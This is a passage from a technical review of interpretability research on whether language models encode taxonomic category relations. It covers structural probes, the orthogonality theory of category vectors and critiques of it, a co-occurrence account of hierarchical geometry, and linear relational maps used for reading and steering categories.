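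The high correlations may partly reflect how the probes were tested. Both words in every pair came from the same sentence, so each could affect the other's activation. The depth test also mixed nouns with verbs. WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchies, so a probe could put many words in the right order just by telling nouns from verbs. Finally, common nouns are likely to appear in both training and test sentences, and a noun's WordNet depth is the same each time, so a probe could memorise it. As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on random trees and got correlations below 0.25 even on the training data. This makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, but random trees can place the same noun at different depths in different sentences, so the control doesn't rule out memorisation of individual nouns' WordNet depths.

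Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. They used 35,352 entries from WordNet's noun hierarchy and left out other parts of speech because a probe could score well by telling them apart. They trained a 200-dimensional distance probe and scored it only on distances between held-out words. The best rank correlation was 0.41 for Llama 2 13B and 0.29 for the much smaller Pythia 1.4B.

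These figures are well below the 0.81 for BERT. The two studies used different models and words, and Limisiewicz and Mareček averaged their correlations over sentences, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of these differences. But a correlation of 0.41 over the whole noun hierarchy means that the probe recovers the broad arrangement and gets much of the detail wrong. Similarly, a two-dimensional probe for mammals placed the largest groups well but not the individual links.

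The middle layers scored best in every model, so a word's starting vector can't fully explain the result. The early layers must also help arrange nouns by category.

Orhan and colleagues found one misleading cue by testing speech models. These reached a correlation of only about 0.1, and models trained on music or environmental sounds scored in the same range. Such models can hardly represent what the words mean, but they can detect the sound shared by "dog" and "hunting dog", which are close together in WordNet. Text models also receive the shared word, so part of their higher score may come from this overlap.

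Orhan and colleagues also question whether probes should be designed to recover exact distances between words. Encoding exactly how far "dog" is from "river" is of little use to a model, as long as it places "dog" nearer to "cat". Their contrastive probe, which is meant to identify which words are linked, reconstructed the links better.

Structural probes are no better than ordinary ones at separating a category from the properties that go with it. A subspace that encoded only wings, beaks and feathers would place robins close to sparrows and far from trout, just as a subspace that encoded the category "bird" would.

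*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the structural probe that uses the length of B(h_i − h_j) to predict how closely two things are related, and its direction to predict the type of relation. Each type has its own learned direction. If category and property relations worked this way, the direction from "robin" to "bird" would differ from the direction from "robin" to "wing".

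Diego-Simón and colleagues haven't tested that case. They gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of invented family trees, metro maps, layouts of objects and similar structures, then probed its activations at the names. In the middle layers, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for whether things were related and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the type of relation. It was near zero in a copy of the model with random weights. The scores fell when the names or the wording were new, so the directions the probes found were partly specific to the examples they were trained on. In family trees, the type of relation was fairly easy to read even in the early layers, probably because names like "James" and "Amelia" indicate who can be a father and who a mother.

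### Distances without a trained probe

A probe can succeed even if the activations as a whole aren't arranged like a taxonomy, because its trained matrix can pick out a weak pattern and discard everything else. Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, tested the activations directly. They gave each model a concept's name and definition, averaged the activations and compared the distances among three concepts at a time.

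The six tests cover every comparison between a concept's parent, its grandparent, a sibling and a "far relative" that shares only the grandparent. For example, a concept should be closer to its parent than to its grandparent or a sibling. Averaged over the six tests, BERT was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for static FastText embeddings and 70.3% for the best model, which was trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings.

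One of the six tests is doubtful because it requires a grandparent to be closer than a sibling, although both are two links away. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues also found no support for this requirement in earlier work. Without that test, BERT's average rises to 60.6% and FastText's to 67.6%, so FastText still scores higher.

The comparison between parents and siblings is more informative. BERT placed the parent closer than the sibling in only 37.9% of cases, and two similar models did so in 37.2% and 42.0%. The models usually put a word like "robin" nearer to a sibling like "sparrow" than to its parent, "bird". We would expect this if distance mainly reflects similarity, since a robin resembles a sparrow in more specific ways than it resembles birds in general.

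A model whose activations fit the expected distances poorly may still be able to identify categories. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues included a model that other researchers had trained to predict hypernyms. It scored 37.7% overall, compared with 53.3% for the model it was built from, so the training had apparently moved its activations further from the expected distances. A model may well represent the category relation in a few directions, or in how it processes them, while most of each activation encodes something else.

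### Controls for a sound test

The shortcuts differ, so no single control excludes them all. A convincing test of a relation probe needs at least the following:

- Training and test pairs should have no words in common, including different forms of the same word. A hypernym-only baseline and mismatched pairs are still necessary, because Levy and colleagues found that classifiers recognise typical category words they have never seen in training.
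- The same probe should fail on random vectors. Cao and colleagues replace the activation of each occurrence with random numbers, retrain the probe and subtract its score. This removes what a probe can gain from knowing how common each relation is. It doesn't remove the benefit of recognising a word, since two occurrences of "animal" receive different random vectors.
- The result should disappear when the researcher shuffles the labels. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) does this in two ways for small WordNet trees of 15 concepts. One shuffle reassigns vectors across the whole vocabulary, which tests whether it matters which vector belongs to which concept. The other only rearranges the 15 vectors within a tree. It keeps all their similarities, so a drop in the score must come from their arrangement, and not merely from the presence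 of related words.
- Reversing a pair should reverse the answer. If a probe labels "bird" a hypernym of "robin", it should label "robin" a hyponym of "bird". Cao and colleagues count a pair as correct on this test only if both answers are right, and they include just one order of each pair in their data so that the probe can't learn the reversal from examples.
- The two words should come from different sentences. Cao and colleagues remove pairs that share a sentence, since appearing together may itself be a clue that words are related, and they raise this as a possible problem with the BERT result of Limisiewicz and Mareček.
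- A test of transitivity should train only on direct links. A probe that has seen "robin, bird" and "bird, animal" may be credited with an inference when it accepts "robin, animal", but only if pairs that skip a level were absent from its training.
- Different samples should lead to similar subspaces. *H-Probes* (2026) applied depth and distance probes to models' reasoning about school mathematics problems, retrained them on five separate subsets of the examples and found broadly similar directions each time. If the directions had changed with every subset, they would have reflected the chosen examples more than the model.

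## Categories as directions: the orthogonality result and its critics

Structural probes look for a taxonomy by fitting a matrix to a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead derived the angles between category vectors from how a vector for "animal" should affect a model's next word. Their main prediction is that the vector for what distinguishes birds from other animals is at a right angle to the vector for what all animals share.

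### From scores to a vector for "animal"

The derivation uses only the last step of a language model, where the activation h gives each token v the score u(v)·h. Park and colleagues first subtract the average unembedding ū from every unembedding. They then rescale the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening:

g(v) = Cov^(−1/2) · (u(v) − ū).

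Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which describes how much they vary along each direction. The activation is rescaled by the inverse transformation, x = Cov^(1/2)·h, so that x·g(v) = u(v)·h − ū·h. The last term is the same for every token, so whitening leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and affects only the angles and lengths that a researcher measures.

The choice of whitening comes from earlier work by Park, Choe and Victor Veitch. They wanted to measure angles so that two concepts are perpendicular whenever one can change without the other, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. They called this measure the causal inner product and estimated it by whitening.

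Now let A be the vector for "animal". Adding A to x should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't affect which animal the model names. If it favoured dogs over cats, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "dog". Adding A changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by

A·g(dog) − A·g(cat),

so these two inner products must be equal. The argument works for any two animal words, which means that they all have the same inner product with A. By the same reasoning, all other words share a single lower value. Park and colleagues choose the origin of the space so that this lower value is zero, and the length of A so that

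A·g(v) = ‖A‖² if v names an animal, and 0 otherwise.

A flat boundary between the two values separates animals from everything else, as in models that treat an attribute as a half-space. Park and colleagues expect training to produce these values only approximately, with animal words clustering around the first and other words around zero.

In this theory, a concept is a set of tokens. "Mammal" is the set containing "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on. One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's.

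### Why the refinement should be perpendicular

Let B be the vector for "bird". The difference B − A has the inner product ‖B‖² − ‖A‖² with every bird word, −‖A‖² with every other animal word, and 0 with all remaining words. Adding it therefore makes birds more likely relative to other animals. Adding A doesn't affect the choice between birds and other animals, because it raises the scores of all animals equally. Under the causal inner product, a vector that doesn't affect a choice is perpendicular to the vector that controls it, so

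A·(B − A) = 0.

The bird vector B is thus the animal vector A plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "bird". The same holds for the fish vector F, so A·B = A·F = ‖A‖² and A·(F − B) = 0. Adding F − B to steer the model from "bird" to "fish" therefore leaves the component along A unchanged. For example, if A = (1, 0, 0), B = (1, 1, 0) and F = (1, 0, 1), then F − B = (0, −1, 1), which changes the kind of animal and has no component along A.

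The definition of A fixes its inner products with word vectors, but B − A is a difference between two concept vectors. The last step of the proof therefore holds only if the chosen measure of angles relates word vectors to concept vectors in the right way. Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared when they centred the unembeddings without whitening them. This doesn't show whether whitening reveals a structure the model learned or produces the right angles itself.

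It also follows that the difference between animal and plant should be perpendicular to the difference between bird and mammal, because the choice between bird and mammal arises only for animals. Successive steps down the hierarchy, such as from organism to animal and from animal to bird, should be perpendicular too. If they are, squared distances add up along a chain of categories, which makes them suitable for structural probes.

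The vectors for three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a triangle whose plane is perpendicular to A. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron, and larger sets form its higher-dimensional equivalents, which Park and colleagues call polytopes.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For each WordNet sense, they collected all the words at or below it in the hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept senses with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

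Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words score high on average but differ little from one another. If μ is the average of the words' whitened vectors and Cov_w is their covariance, the concept's vector points along Cov_w⁻¹μ, and its length is the component of μ in that direction. Most concepts have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so a direct estimate of Cov_w would be unreliable. They corrected for this with shrinkage, a standard method that mixes in an equal amount of variance in every direction.

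Park and colleagues first checked whether such vectors exist. They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and projected the held-out 30% onto it, using a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for others. The held-out words averaged close to 1, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out words fell to about 0. The vectors therefore capture something that a category's words share, including words not used in the estimate.

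Next they added the difference between the animal and plant vectors, scaled to unit length, to the activation. This raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06. Two other pairs of contrasts gave similar results. However, the change for reptile and mammal words had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, and a shift of that size changes the ratio of two words' probabilities by a factor of more than three. Adding the vector therefore affected some pairs substantially, even though the average change was close to zero.

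This experiment is also weaker than an ordinary intervention. Because the model's last step is linear, the change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, and it is the same for every sentence. The result therefore follows from the unembeddings alone and gives no evidence of how the model behaves when it processes text.

To test for right angles, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the corresponding child vector minus the parent vector. The cosine was close to zero throughout the hierarchy, but far from zero when they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept. They took this as evidence against the simplest objection, that nearly all vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Results were similar for the verb hierarchy and for the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B,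 a larger model from Meta.

### Right angles without meaning

Critics ran the published code on words that they thought should not show the pattern. They used emotion words, grouped into categories such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated things each. Both sets produced right angles much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed polytopes. The critics then replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones, kept the lists of animal words, and found the same geometry.

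The emotion words are weak evidence against the theory. Joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, and the theory predicts that a sadness word scores zero on "joy", like any other word outside that category. The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because their meanings are opposite.

The nonsense categories and random vectors pose a more serious problem. Random vectors carry no information about animals, so a pattern that appears in them can't be evidence that a model has learned what animals are.

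The number of dimensions partly explains the orthogonality. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening adds to the effect. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening would make all the tokens almost exactly perpendicular, regardless of what the model had learned. Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular, but most pairs may still come close.

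The polytopes are even easier to explain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions would almost never do either, so the triangle formed by mammal, bird and fish is hardly evidence for the theory.

The right angles between parents and refinements need a different explanation. If the parent vector A and the child vector B were perpendicular, A·(B − A) would be −‖A‖², not zero. Random vectors can satisfy the prediction only because the parent's words include the child's.

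### Averages of nested sets

A short calculation shows how. Suppose the tokens have orthonormal vectors, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Let the parent vector p be the average of m tokens, and the child vector c the average of k of those m. Then

p·p = m × 1/m² = 1/m,

p·c = k × (1/m) × (1/k) = 1/m,

p·(c − p) = 0.

The parent is exactly perpendicular to the difference, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues give an example in which the child is {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent adds France, scientist and diamond. (The vectors must be averages. With sums, p·(c − p) would be k − m.)

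Now replace the parent with a wrong one, q, the average of m tokens that include none of the child's. Then q·c = 0, so q·(c − q) = −1/m. The length of q is 1/√m and the length of c − q is √(1/k + 1/m), which gives

cos(q, c − q) = −√(k / (m + k)).

For m = 10 and k = 5, the cosine is −0.58. Meaningless vectors therefore give a cosine of zero for the true parent and one far from zero for a wrong parent, the same contrast Park and colleagues found in Gemma. Their comparison with random parents shows that the right angles don't come from high dimensions alone, but it doesn't rule out nesting as the cause.

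Park and colleagues were aware of this problem. Their paper includes a similar proof for averages of random vectors, and their shuffled unembeddings also produced right angles. They therefore re-estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its concept's tokens, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real unembeddings but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They concluded from this difference that the right angles reflect meaning.

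### How far the calculation reaches

The calculation uses plain averages, while Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator, but both give the same vector for orthonormal tokens. Every token has the inner product 1/m with the average, so the tokens don't vary along that direction. Correcting for covariance therefore doesn't turn the vector, and neither does shrinkage, which treats all directions alike. The calculation is an approximation for shuffled unembeddings, because real tokens are only roughly perpendicular and a category with more than 2,048 tokens can't consist of perpendicular vectors.

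It can also be extended to the 70% samples. The parent's sample has 0.7m tokens and the child's has 0.7k, and on average they share 0.49k. Now p·p = 1/(0.7m), while p·c is still 1/m, and the cosine becomes approximately

−0.3 / √(m/k − 0.4).

For m = 10 and k = 5, this is −0.24, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention for shuffled unembeddings. The table compares the calculation with their results for the real unembeddings.

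| Comparison | Orthonormal vectors (m = 10, k = 5) | Gemma's real unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| True parent, all tokens | 0 | near 0 |
| Wrong parent | −0.58 | far from 0 |
| True parent, separate 70% samples | −0.24 | near 0 |

Gemma differs from meaningless vectors only in the last row. The difference is real, so the critics' explanation is incomplete, but very little structure is enough to produce it.

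Suppose each of a parent's 100 tokens is the sum of a private unit vector and a common vector s, all perpendicular to one another, and s has a squared length of only 0.1. Any two of these tokens then have a barely noticeable cosine of 0.09. Averaging keeps s intact while the private vectors largely average out, so s dominates the parent vector. With 50 of the tokens in the child, the cosine in the 70% test moves from −0.24 to −0.08. Held-out tokens score 0.88 on the parent vector, where the theory predicts 1. Park's estimator again gives the same vectors as plain averaging.

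In this example the child can be any 50 of the 100 tokens, so a random half of the animals would pass the test as well as the birds do. Near-zero cosines in the 70% test are therefore evidence that the parent's words have something in common, but not necessarily that the model represents the child as a category.

Some of the agreement with the theory also comes from how Park and colleagues estimate the vectors. For plain averages over complete sets, the cosine is zero whenever the child's words have the same average score on the parent vector as the parent's other words. Linear discriminant analysis tends to bring the cosine closer to zero because it looks for directions along which all the words in a category score nearly alike.

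### Similarity between categories

Park and colleagues also compared the concept vectors to each other. Concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors, as the theory predicts, since the vectors for siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" both contain the vector for "animal". Shuffling the unembeddings removed the similarity between siblings but not between parents and children, whose word sets overlap. The similarity between siblings, which have few or no words in common, is therefore better evidence of learned structure than the right angles are.

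Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, used these similarities to compare seven text-only models with versions of the same models further trained on images and text. In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images was better at answering questions about written descriptions of scenes when a word in the question, such as "dog", was replaced with a broader one, such as "animal". Qin and colleagues wanted to know whether image training had changed the models' taxonomies or only how well they used them.

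Qin and colleagues applied Park's method to every model, computed the cosines between all pairs of WordNet concepts, and measured the rank correlation between the resulting tables. Within each pair of models, the correlation was 0.95 to 0.99. The correlation with distances in WordNet was much lower, at 0.38 to 0.43 for the models trained on images and 0.39 to 0.43 for the text-only ones. The models in most pairs also did about equally well when asked directly whether, for example, a cat is a feline. The researchers concluded that image training improves the use of taxonomic knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself largely unchanged.

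The high correlations within pairs are partly expected, because image training started from the text-only model and the two sets of unembeddings therefore had a common origin. The overlaps between word sets are also the same for both models, which alone makes some of the cosines similar. The method examines only the unembeddings, so it would miss a change in the taxonomy elsewhere in the network. It can still show that the large gain in accuracy of some models did not come with a comparable change in their unembeddings.

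### A taxonomy from word counts

Any component that a category's words share must come from training. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a 2026 paper by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, traces it to how often words appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" and "plant" occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

The paper measures co-occurrence with

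M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the words. M is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier research had shown that word2vec learns vectors whose inner products approximate M. The eigenvectors of M are then the main components of the word vectors, meaning the patterns along which the words differ, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation its component accounts for.

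Nava and Wyart prove their result under idealised assumptions:

- The words form a regular tree, in which every word above the bottom level has two branches below it. (They extend part of the proof to trees with more branches.)
- M(i, j) depends only on the number of links between the two words, so that M(i, j) = f(d), with no random variation.
- The function f is positive and strictly decreasing, so words further apart in the tree occur together less often.

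They also assume that the word vectors reproduce M in full, which requires that M has no negative eigenvalues.

Under these assumptions, each component is either constant across each level of the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single word. The largest component has the same sign for every word, so it doesn't separate any branches. Among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree account for at least as much variation as those lower down, so broad divisions come before fine ones.

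Four words are enough to show why. Flowers and trees are plants, while birds and fish are animals. Two plants are two links apart, as are two animals, but a plant and an animal are four links apart. The matrix for "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" has these eigenvalues:

| Component | Pattern over the four words | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | (1, 1, 1, 1) | f(0) + f(2) + 2f(4) |
| Plants against animals | (1, 1, −1, −1) | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) |
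| Flower against tree | (1, −1, 0, 0) | f(0) − f(2) |
| Bird against fish | (0, 0, 1, −1) | f(0) − f(2) |

Under the third assumption, f(2) is greater than f(4), so the division into plants and animals accounts for more variation than the finer divisions. Nava and Wyart fitted f(d) = 1.967·e^(−1.235d) to real counts. With this function, the eigenvalues are 2.16, 2.11, 1.80 and 1.80.

They took the counts from English Wikipedia and limited the vocabulary to nouns with one clearly dominant sense, which left 11,735 words. On average, M was positive for words close together in WordNet and fell roughly exponentially with distance, as the theory assumes. They computed word2vec-style vectors from the counts and sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. They then compared the leading components with the predicted ones, using the measure of subspace overlap that Sakata and colleagues applied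 to category subspaces.

The overlap was well above that of shuffled vectors for trees of organisms and trees of mental concepts, and the pattern held across the other parts of WordNet where such trees could be built. Only 21 WordNet concepts had enough suitable words below them for a 15-word tree. For seven-word trees, 144 concepts had enough, and the overlap was higher than that of shuffled vectors for most of them. Gemma 2B's unembeddings gave similar results with or without whitening, although alignment was much weaker for activations in the middle layers. In an example with organisms, Gemma's second component separated plants from animals, and the next two separated finer groups.

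The division into broad and then fine categories also appears in unwhitened vectors, which matters for the dispute over Park's method. Whitening may help produce right angles, but it can't be responsible for that division.

Nava and Wyart then tried to reproduce Park's right angles without a language model. They calculated f for every pair of words from their distance in WordNet, built vectors with those inner products, and applied Park's estimator with separate 70% samples. The cosines between parents and refinements were again close to zero, while those for randomly chosen parents were not. Held-out words also scored higher on their category's vector than random words did, though with more scatter than in Gemma. The right angles were only approximate even in these noise-free vectors, whereas Park's theory predicts exact right angles, with any deviations due to imperfect training.

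This is strong evidence that the pattern doesn't require a mechanism for hierarchies inside the model. It is weaker evidence that word counts alone produce the pattern, because the artificial vectors were built from the fitted curve and the WordNet tree, so they already contained the taxonomy. Real counts scatter around the curve, and the theory ignores this scatter. The tests on word2vec-style vectors partly address this, since those vectors came from actual counts, but they checked the order of the divisions and not the right angles. The theory also doesn't explain how training a transformer leads to the same geometry as word2vec.

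The proof also doesn't depend on what the links in the tree mean. The same broad-to-fine divisions would follow for a regular tree of parts, such as one running from body to arm to hand to finger, if co-occurrence fell with distance along the tree. So even a perfect match with the theory would not show that a model represents "is a kind of" as a distinct relation.

### What remains of a functional reading

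Park and colleagues say the vectors are perpendicular because the model has to be able to switch from birds to fish without affecting whether the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart reply that this arrangement may be useful, but that it doesn't arise because it is useful.

Their account of the structure's origin doesn't settle whether the model uses it, since a structure that comes from word statistics can still affect the network's computation. If the words of a category share a component, that component has a limited function in the model's last step, because moving an activation along it raises the scores of all those words. The held-out words in Park's first test are good evidence that many categories have such a component.

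A test of whether the model uses this structure would have to check whether activations move along the animal vector when a sentence calls for an animal, and whether deleting that component, as in amnesic probing, makes animal words less likely. Park and colleagues' intervention doesn't answer this question, because its result is the same for every sentence. Their method also applies only to the final layer and, as Sakata and colleagues point out, to single-token concepts, so it can't, for instance, place Babe Ruth among baseball players.

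The functional reading is weakest for relations. In Park's theory, the step from "animal" to "bird" is one vector and the step from "plant" to "tree" is another, and the two need not be similar. "Is a kind of" has no vector of its own. The theory represents it only through the right angle between the parent category's vector and the step from parent to child, which follows from the child's words being a subset of the parent's.

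Properties define sets of words too. Park and colleagues' examples of concepts include living in a house and living in water, which they define the same way as "mammal" and "bird". If Gemma had a vector for "winged", the theory would predict a right angle between it and the step from "winged" to "robin", just as it does for "bird" and the step from "bird" to "robin". Their tests used only WordNet's category links, so they don't show whether real property vectors behave this way. If property vectors do, the right angles can't be used to tell category relations from property relations.

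## Linear maps from a concept to its category

Other researchers wanted to study earlier layers and longer names than Park and colleagues' method allows, so they fit a linear map from a concept's activation to a vector from which the model predicts the concept's category. Inverting the map gives a direction for each category, which they can use to read a concept's category or try to change it.

### Approximating a relation with a matrix

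Suppose a model reads "A robin is a kind of" and predicts "bird". Let s be the activation at "robin" in an early or middle layer, and o the last activation, from which the model scores the next token. Everything the model computes between the two is a complicated function, o = F(s). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it by

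R(s) = W·s + b,

with the same matrix W and vector b for every subject of a relation. The W and b that turn "robin" into "bird" should therefore also turn "salmon" into "fish".

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model's Jacobian J instead of training it. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each component of o changes when each component of s changes slightly. F has a different Jacobian for each subject, so they averaged J over eight examples to get W. The vector b is the average of F(s) − J·s over the same examples. The resulting map tended to underestimate how much o changes, so they multiplied W by a constant, which was 2.25 for the model GPT-J.

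The tests covered 47 relations and used only facts that the model got right. For almost half the relations, the map predicted the same next token as the full model more than 60% of the time. It failed for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

To change the output from o to another output o′, one inverts the map and adds W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s. An exact inverse works badly because it magnifies noise. If W shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, the inverse stretches that direction, and any error in it, a hundredfold. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a low-rank inverse, which keeps only the directions that W transmits most strongly. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became the model's top prediction.

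Their relations include a category relation, some properties and some places. These are the scores for GPT-J:

| Relation | Map agrees with the model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Category of an object | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Phase of a substance (such as liquid) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Country of a city | 0.44 | 0.89 |

A linear map works about as well for the two properties as for the category, so a good linear fit does not show that a relation is taxonomic. Small differences between the scores mean little, because GPT-J gave the correct outside colour for only about 12 fruits and the correct category for about 53 objects.

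The low agreement for cities may be due to the choice of layer rather than a difference in how models represent places. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best edits, which for cities was layer 2, and the model may not have worked out much about a city by that layer.

The averaged Jacobian can also miss a linear relation. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared it with a linear probe trained to reproduce the model's own answers about sentences, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe recovered the answers about tense well, but the averaged Jacobian did not. The Jacobian came close to the probe only when the question was whether a sentence was true. Its results also depended heavily on the constant that multiplies W.

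The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of sentences and only had to choose from a short list of answers. The two methods also used different prompts. But the comparison still shows that a poor fit from averaged Jacobians is weak evidence that a relation is nonlinear.

### A direction for each category

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted map to find concept vectors. In their method, a concept is a relation together with an answer, such as "located in France". Its vector is

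v = average of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1,

where W† is the low-rank inverse and the average runs over examples with that answer. To classify a city, they compare its activation with the vectors for all the countries and choose the one with the largest inner product. To move Paris to Germany, they subtract the "located in France" vector from the activation at "Paris" and add the "located in Germany" vector, in every layer.

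They made three changes to the original method. They averaged over all the tokens of an answer to distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton". They took the answer's activation from an earlier layer instead of the last one, and fitted the map only to facts that the model got right.

On Llama 2 7B, the vectors identified the right answer with 0.81 accuracy, and edits succeeded at a rate of 0.78. A support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on the same activations, scored 0.73 for accuracy and 0.69 for edits. Chanin and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. This is easier than making the new answer the top prediction, so their edit scores are not comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.

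Performance was best when the inverse kept about 200 of the 4,096 directions. Vectors from earlier layers were better for changing answers, while vectors from later layers, up to layer 19, were better for reading them. Chanin and colleagues suggest that early activations don't yet contain all the relevant facts about the subject.

A result from Chanin and colleagues suggests that W captures something common to many of a relation's answers, not just one of them. When they fitted a map to a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if the example's answer differed from the concept they were looking for, but 0.31 if it was the same. So a map fitted to a city in Costa Rica was more useful for finding "located in England" than one fitted to an English city. Chanin and colleagues can't explain the gap. Christ and colleagues also found that what W captures may be a broad property such as "country" rather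 than a particular relation.

The method needs at least one example of every answer and assumes that each subject has only one answer. That assumption fits taxonomies poorly, since a robin is a bird, a vertebrate and an animal.

### Five hierarchies in four models

Sakata and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a separate map for each step up a hierarchy. They used hierarchies from five domains:

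- locations, such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia
- organisms, such as panther, Carnivora and mammal
- organisations, such as Toyota, automotive company and company
- persons, grouped by occupation
- research topics, grouped by field.

Each domain has two or three steps, which makes 12 maps. Sakata and colleagues estimated each map from eight examples, using two Llama models and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only links that the model could identify in a multiple-choice question, and tested the maps on held-out branches of the hierarchies. Like Chanin and colleagues, they counted an edit as successful if the new category scored higher than the old one.

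The table shows the average scores over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted linear map | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average activation of a category's members | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random direction of the same length | not applicable | 0.0014 |

The score for random directions rules out that any large enough change would move the answer to the new category. When Sakata and colleagues assigned the wrong parents to the test concepts, accuracy fell to 0.007, so the method wasn't scoring well just by favouring common categories.

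The edits were not very precise. Sakata and colleagues applied each one to a concept from a third category, which it shouldn't have affected. For example, an edit from Japan to France shouldn't affect a city in Brazil. The edits made a previously correct answer wrong 21% of the time, compared with 19% for the support vector machine's edits.

Accuracy and steering also varied by domain. Organisations had the highest accuracy (0.93) but a middling steering score (0.57), while locations scored 0.68 on both. Research topics scored lowest on both, with 0.52 for accuracy and 0.33 for steering.

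Steering worked best in the early layers. Editing layers 1 to 10 had a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for layers 12 to 21 and almost zero for later layers. This is surprising because Sakata and colleagues had estimated the map from layers 12 and 21. By layer 12, later tokens have probably already received the relevant information from the concept, so changing the concept's own activation from that layer on has little effect.

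### Separate directions for each domain

Keeping about 150 to 250 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 directions gave the best results. Sakata and colleagues found this range by trying different numbers on the test data, but they had already chosen 160 using separate data. Categories therefore take up a small part of the activation, though far more than a single "is a kind of" direction.

If a model used one operation to get from any concept to its category, one map should serve for every domain and every level. To test this, Sakata and colleagues compared maps that covered more or less of the data:

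| What each map covers | Number of maps | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One level, all domains | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One domain, all levels | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One level of one domain | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The single map read categories surprisingly well but was much worse at changing them. Using a separate map for each domain recovered most of the lost steering, while using a separate map for each level recovered hardly any. The single map was at a disadvantage because Sakata and colleagues fitted the shared maps to examples that included links the model might not know, and because it had only eight examples to cover all five domains.

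When maps fitted in one domain were tested in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The maps' subspaces also overlapped less across domains than within them.

The maps' success at reading categories across domains may have a simpler explanation than a general category relation. The activation at "panther" probably resembles the one at "mammal" more than the one at "bird", so a map that did little more than preserve such resemblances could choose the right category in any domain. It would do the same for a property if the activation at the property's name resembled the activations at the names of things that have it. Sakata and colleagues didn't test their maps on properties.

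### Similar shapes

Although the domains use different directions, Sakata and colleagues found that the category vectors are arranged similarly in each domain. They compared the arrangements using persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points, because the vectors couldn't be matched one by one. Nothing in the organism domain corresponds to Japan, for example.

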